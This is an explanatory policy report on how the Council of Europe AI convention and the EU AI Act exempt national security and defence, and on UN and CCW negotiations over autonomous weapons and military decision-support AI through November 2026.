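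Governments could not reuse the competence argument they had made in the EU because, as Ævarsdóttir noted, the Council of Europe's powers over national security are not limited. Its updated data protection convention, another civilian text, covers the processing of personal data for national security and allows exceptions to particular rules. The negotiators could have followed that model. One option in their December 2023 draft was close to it, and Ævarsdóttir based her own amendment on that option.

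Governments had a legal reason to leave out defence that they did not have for national security. The Council of Europe's founding statute puts "matters relating to national defence" outside the organisation's scope, and the explanatory report quotes this to justify paragraph 4. Babická and Giacomin read the phrase as covering subjects such as military spending, alliances and the conduct of operations, while the organisation keeps its authority over human rights wherever they are at issue. The Strasbourg court's jurisdiction over military action supports their reading.

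The reply to the objection is that states must obey the European Convention on Human Rights whether or not the AI convention applies, and the explanatory report says so for both security and defence. The reply is correct, so neither exemption makes any previously unlawful use of AI lawful.

But the AI convention's value lies in the procedures it adds, since it was never meant to create rights. The exemptions remove those procedures. A government that relies on an exemption does not have to assess an AI system's effects on human rights in advance, consider whether to ban it, or put it under the convention's oversight body. The Strasbourg court usually becomes involved after the harm, and only if somebody knows enough to complain. A person wrongly flagged by an intelligence agency's software may never find out. Babická and Giacomin also note that the court has been inconsistent about how much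 leeway it gives governments in security cases.

The older European Convention on Human Rights does require some preparation. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)* (2023) interpreted the right to life in Article 2 as obliging states to define in law the limited circumstances in which they may use such weapons. This duty does not specify how an army should examine its training data or who should review a targeting program before its first use. The European Court of Human Rights also has no jurisdiction over the AI convention's signatories outside Europe, such as the United States and Israel, which have human rights obligations under other treaties but are not subject to an equivalent court.

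The Conference of INGOs, which represents non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, argued that a treaty that only adapts existing rights to AI gives states no reason to seek an exemption. If an intelligence service already complies with human rights law, an assessment would record how it does so. Secrecy is a reasonable concern, but it is a better reason to limit who may read the assessment than to go without one.

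On 18 April 2024 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe proposed such a compromise in its *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024). It asked the governments to delete the defence paragraph and let states restrict the convention only where "necessary to protect" their national security or defence interests. The Assembly voted 66 to 0 in favour, according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*. Under the proposal, an army could have kept the details of a targeting system secret, but it would have needed a reason to skip the assessment entirely. A month later the Committee of Ministers adopted the convention with both exemptions in place.

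### Signatures and ratifications

The convention is not yet in force. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* says it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories: 15 Council of Europe states, five other countries and the EU. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026, so the convention needed at least four more ratifications. Until it enters into force, it imposes no duties, so its exemptions have no practical effect.

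When it ratified the convention, the EU declared that it would apply the convention's principles to private companies through the AI Act, and that other EU laws might contribute. Because of the Act's military exclusion, the convention would add very little to a European arms manufacturer's obligations, even if the convention's Article 3 did not mention defence. Norway also declared that it would apply the principles to private companies, but did not tie this to any particular law. The exemptions in Article 3 still limit what Norway's commitment covers.

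### The Assembly and the commissioner on military AI

The Assembly had taken up autonomous weapons before the convention existed. In its January 2023 resolution, it called for binding rules, preferably through the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). If the CCW talks had no chance of success, it wanted governments to consider starting the work at the Council of Europe. It evidently did not think the statute's wording on defence ruled this out, though only the governments could act on the suggestion.

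The Council of Europe's later texts on military AI are more tentative. In March 2025 the legal affairs committee of its Parliamentary Assembly tabled a motion, *Ensuring lawful and ethical use of artificial intelligence in warfare* (2025), which commits only those who signed it. The committee noted that the AI convention excluded defence, and wanted the Assembly to examine whether military AI can distinguish soldiers from civilians and how much human oversight it needs.

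On 24 June 2026 the full Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe returned to the subject in *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (2026). The resolution asks states to engage in "a comprehensive reflection on the need to regulate" new AI, including systems for national security and defence, while removing barriers to innovation. In 2024 the Assembly had offered governments replacement wording for the convention, but in 2026 it urged them to ratify the convention and asked only for reflection on the part left out. The resolution also recommends HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing the effects of AI on human rights. Defence ministries could adopt this method voluntarily, but the resolution does not specifically ask them to.

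The Council of Europe's human rights commissioner, Michael O'Flaherty, addressed military AI more directly in *AI in conflict* (2026), a statement of 13 November that opens with a warning about an automated "factory of targets". Ancsy (2026) reported in *Európa Tanács* that O'Flaherty called for rules on the military use of AI and said that people must keep meaningful control over the use of force, which is also Stop Killer Robots' standard. He warned that technology developed for war can move into civilian life, where people can use it to manipulate information or disrupt infrastructure. He looked to the UN for a legal remedy and urged governments to advance a treaty on autonomous weapons at their meeting in Geneva the following week.

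## Attempts to close the gap, 2025 to December 2026

After both European texts were settled, Stop Killer Robots argued its case on military AI at the United Nations. In December 2024 the General Assembly had asked Secretary-General António Guterres to collect views on military uses of AI other than lethal autonomous weapons. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, counted 49 submissions, 31 of them from states.

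Stop Killer Robots' 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* asks first for a treaty to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons systems. The campaign added that a treaty "alone may not be enough", and it wanted states to develop the other legal instruments needed to keep meaningful human control over AI in the use of force. It said this work should be domestic, regional and international, which could include EU law, although the campaign did not make that connection. The submission does not name the AI Act or the AI convention, or repeat the 2023 demand for an end to blanket exemptions.

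### Why a treaty might not be enough

The argument for further instruments is mostly about decision support systems. The campaign cited reports that Israel had used such software in Gaza to suggest people to strike, and that its forces approved vast numbers of these suggestions quickly and with minimal checks.

If a program lists several hundred people and an officer spends a few seconds on each name, the officer can learn almost nothing about each target and will tend to accept what the program proposes, which researchers call automation bias. Because a person formally chooses every target, the system is not an autonomous weapon, but in practice the software chooses them. The campaign concluded that such strikes "do not sit far from" autonomous ones.

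An army could also connect the same software to an armed drone that attacks whatever is on the list, which would make the combination an autonomous weapon. A treaty that ignored the software until then would apply only after the army had finished most of the development.

The comparison with autonomous strikes holds only where approval is nominal. An officer who has time, access to the underlying intelligence and the authority to refuse is making a real decision, and good software might improve it. A rule on decision support would therefore have to regulate the approval itself, for instance by specifying what the officer must see before agreeing to a strike. The submission contains no such standard. Its evidence also came from reports about one army, and the campaign acknowledged that few reports covered other states' use of these tools.

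Guterres published his report in June 2025 and recommended that states set up a dedicated process on military AI. In December, the General Assembly took the smaller step of calling a three-day informal exchange in Geneva for June 2026. The vote was 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against.

### Voluntary principles and civilian models

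Before the exchange, governments met at the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. The Netherlands and South Korea had started these summits in 2023. The first produced a "Call to Action" and the second a "Blueprint for Action", neither binding. In a press release during the third, Stop Killer Robots (2026) called for "laws – not guidelines" and said it expected another unenforceable text. Elizabeth Minor, its head of policy, wanted the military AI under discussion at REAIM to face the same legal scrutiny as autonomous weapons. She also repeated a concern from 2023 that technology often moves from the battlefield to policing and border control.

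Voluntary texts can attract governments that would refuse a treaty. The United States itself proposed a political declaration on responsible military AI in 2023, and 45 countries had endorsed it by that November (Clapp, *Defence and artificial intelligence*, briefing for the European Parliament, 2025). But a government can abandon such a commitment whenever its policy changes. On returning to office, President Trump revoked Biden administration AI policies that he considered a restriction on innovation.

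The Geneva exchange of 15 to 17 June 2026 came closer than any other UN meeting to addressing the European exemptions. Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research suggested that states build on the AI rules they already had. Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026) took up the idea in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* and listed the AI Act and the AI convention among the possible foundations. All three work for ARTICLE 19 or Privacy International, which are human rights organisations.

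They argue that military AI does not develop separately from civilian AI. It often uses general-purpose models and commercial products, and the suppliers increasingly sell to both markets. They also argue that ordinary human rights law covers decisions on research, procurement and data collection, even if an army later uses the system in a war. For example, if a state collects people's biometric data for a target list, it affects their privacy even if no attack follows. Joris and her colleagues complained that delegates treated such data as a neutral technical input.

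They did not discuss the defence exemptions in both European texts. States could still borrow the contents of those texts without the exemptions. Documenting training data, assessing risks and having an oversight body would make sense for a targeting program. But the same governments had recently decided not to apply these duties to their armed forces, and the proposal gives them no new reason to reconsider.

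The Stop Killer Robots Youth Network told the meeting that voluntary guidance would not be enough, and asked for legal limits on the most dangerous military applications, along with testing and auditability. The official programme included one hour on existing and proposed rules. The United States and Israel did not take an active part. The participants agreed on further exchanges but not on what these should produce, a decision that passed to the General Assembly.

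The UN has repeated the European division between civilian and military AI. In 2025 it set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and Bruun and colleagues point out that both mandates cover only non-military uses.

### European money and European resolutions

The EU's only binding rule on autonomous weapons is a condition on funding from the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research and development. The fund's regulation requires research projects that involve autonomous weapons to include meaningful human control. Clapp explains that a project to develop lethal autonomous weapons should not qualify if people lack such control over selecting and engaging targets in strikes against individuals. Early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures may still receive funding.

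Minor has called this rule positive but insufficient. The rule puts the campaign's standard into an EU law and shows that the EU can attach conditions to military AI that it funds. But it does not stop a member state from developing the same weapon with its own budget. France alone planned in 2024 to redirect €2 billion of its defence budget to AI. The regulation also leaves much to interpretation, because governments and researchers still disagree about what meaningful human control requires. The reference to strikes against individuals makes it less clear how the rule applies to a drone that targets only tanks.

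The European Parliament went further in its resolutions of 2018 and 2021, which urged member states' governments to work for a worldwide ban on weapons that operate without meaningful human control, but it cannot compel them to do so. It is fairly open to other military AI, which it thinks could protect soldiers and civilians, provided that people stay in command and legally accountable. In 2024 it approved the AI Act, including the military exclusion.

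Some analysts want the EU to write a separate framework for military AI, modelled on the AI Act's risk levels. One argument Clapp reports, similar to the campaign's in 2023, is that purely national rules make less sense when the effects cross borders and EU countries already develop military technology together. The European Defence Agency, which coordinates military projects between member states, has been mapping the requirements for a common system to validate and certify military AI. Certification could check whether a product is reliable and secure, but would not by itself give rights to the people the product identifies or targets.

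Recent EU policy has focused on increasing the use of AI in defence. The Commission's Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 made defence one of 11 priority sectors and promised faster development of AI for command and control. Bruun and colleagues describe this as a departure from the EU's usual separation of civilian and military AI. Although the strategy promotes both, the AI Act still regulates only civilian AI, even after its 2026 amendments.

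### The approach to the Review Conference

The campaign's main hope for 2026 was the Seventh Review Conference of the CCW, which the treaty's 128 parties had scheduled for 16 to 20 November. An expert group had spent three years on "a set of elements of an instrument", under a mandate that left open whether the instrument would be binding. Support had grown for a two-tier structure that would prohibit systems that armies cannot use without breaking the law of armed conflict and restrict the others.

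The group adopted its final report by consensus in early September. The Dutch government, whose diplomat Robert in den Bosch had chaired the group, called it a significant breakthrough, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reported that by then 76 states wanted to move to negotiations, 70 of them CCW parties with a vote.

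In August, Stop Killer Robots had published its demands for the conference in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). It wanted a mandate to negotiate a legal instrument within one year. It also wanted the negotiators to ban autonomous weapons that target people, which the expert group's text did not do. In case the parties could not reach consensus, the campaign pointed to Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a state or group of states propose a negotiating conference. The UN must convene the conference if a majority of the parties, at least 65, agree.

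On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a mandate to negotiate a protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of the two years. A week later, 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee for the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Nine abstained, and Russia, the United States, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Løvold (2026) noted in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines. He also quoted the campaign, which said states should reject a mandate for anything less than a protocol as "a meaningless waste of resources".

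### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Russia blocked the agenda on Monday, the conference's first day, but a clear majority supported negotiating a protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states backed a one-year deadline. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives Stop Killer Robots' count at midweek. That position was more demanding than the one 163 states took in the October vote, when they supported an "instrument" without deciding whether it should be binding.

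*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the fullest account of what happened next, and Løvold plainly sympathises with the states that wanted a treaty. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark text still in dispute. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". Another disputed sentence suggested that the result would mainly clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

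On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The majority made repeated concessions during the night. The protocol first became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol", and the presumption was then removed.

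At about two in the morning, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both phrases had been removed, and on Saturday 21 November the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The deadline is 2028, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

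Russia's objection to a single word decided the outcome in the last hours, but the United States had also worked to weaken the text. According to a Swissinfo report excerpted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), the United States was among the states that opposed a specific mandate to negotiate binding rules. Because the CCW works by consensus, either country could have blocked the majority on its own.

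Nicole van Rooijen, the campaign's executive director, responded that "delaying the creation of a legally binding instrument puts civilians and humanity at risk". The campaign also said the outcome was disappointing and reflected the lowest common denominator. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided over the conference, welcomed "a significant step forward".

The wording gives some support to the Swiss reading. The old mandate was for elements of an instrument, while the new one is for the instrument itself and sets a date. But the parties have not agreed that the instrument will be binding or prohibit anything, and any one of them can block the result in 2028. Under the standard the campaign set in October, this mandate should have been rejected.

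The outcome also weakens the justification for the AI Act's military exclusion. EU governments had argued that international law was the better framework for lethal force, but it still has no specific rules on autonomous weapons. Many of these governments did try to develop it, which was consistent with their argument. Belgium, Denmark, Spain and Sweden, which had all wanted national security kept out of the Act, were among 42 CCW parties that declared in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons.

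### The case against binding rules

Among the states that oppose a treaty, the United States holds that the existing law of armed conflict is sufficient to govern autonomous weapons. Whatever technology an attacker uses, that law requires them to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. American officials also argue that autonomous weapons could have humanitarian benefits. Russia similarly contends that they might aim more accurately and so kill fewer civilians. It also contends that there is no precedent for banning an entire class of weapons in advance.

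In 2025, states that consider existing law adequate told the expert group that it should continue its technical exchanges and clarify how that law applies. The United States accepted that human judgment and control help commanders comply with the law, but denied that they are legal requirements in their own right. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considered them already implicit in the law. This disagreement explains why delegates argued in November over words such as "clarify" and "codify". A protocol requiring human control would create a new duty if the American view is right, but would put an existing duty in writing if the Austrian view is right.

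The argument about accuracy is reasonable, but it supports drafting a treaty carefully more than having no treaty. A weapon that reliably recognises tanks may be less dangerous to civilians than a tired gunner, and a two-tier treaty could permit such a weapon under conditions.

Russia's point about precedent is weaker. In 1995 the CCW's own parties banned blinding laser weapons before armies had begun to use them in battle. A ban on autonomous weapons would also no longer be pre-emptive, since the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes these weapons as already a reality and spreading fast.

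Nobody disputes that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, which makes the claim that it is sufficient harder to dismiss. But states have discussed these weapons in the CCW since 2014 and still disagree about whether the law requires a person to control each attack, so a commander who wants to obey the law cannot tell from it whether that control is required.

China supports a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons but not on developing them. It defines these weapons so narrowly, as indiscriminate systems without any human oversight, that existing law arguably already prohibits them.

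### What a weapons treaty would cover

Even a strong treaty would not cover most of the software that Fanucci and Connolly listed in 2023, because that software neither selects targets nor applies force. The table compares such a treaty with the other remedy, deleting the AI Act's military exclusion.

| Use in the 2023 post | Treaty on autonomous weapons | AI Act without the military exclusion |
|---|---|---|
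| Sensors that detect threats and predict ships' behaviour | Only if they trigger an attack without a person choosing the target | Not a listed high-risk use |
| Battlefield maps that identify targets | Not while a person decides on each attack | Not a listed high-risk use |
| Face recognition to detect infiltrators | Only if a weapon attacks on the basis of the match | High-risk |
| Software that sorts job applications | No | High-risk |
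| Programs that measure trainees' progress | No | Possibly high-risk |
| Autonomous vehicles that carry personnel | No, unless the vehicle can also attack by itself | Mostly a matter for vehicle safety law |

The two remedies hardly overlap, and neither would do much about the battlefield map or other decision support systems. The treaty would not apply because a person approves each attack. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include choosing military targets, so the Act would impose few duties on most such software. This gap is the practical reason for the further legal instruments the campaign requested in 2025. The campaign has not yet published a draft of one.

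Surveillance and intelligence analysis would also stay outside a weapons treaty, even when they contribute to an attack. For example, an agency might search phone records for suspected fighters and pass the names to an army. The search applies no force, so the treaty would not govern how the agency obtained the data or how often its software was wrong. If an autonomous weapon later used those names, the treaty would regulate the attack but probably not the search.

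The treaty's scope would depend on definitions that the expert group had not settled by the end of 2025. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, partly to keep guided missiles out. Most other states thought that selection already included identification, and that adding "identify" might exclude too much. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal". Most states preferred to drop it because it could exclude weapons that injure people or destroy objects without killing.

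Many governments welcomed a separate UN meeting in New York in May 2025 because it let them discuss the use of autonomous weapons in law enforcement, which the Geneva talks had largely left out. A protocol limited to armed conflict would not apply to a robot that could fire on its own during ordinary policing.
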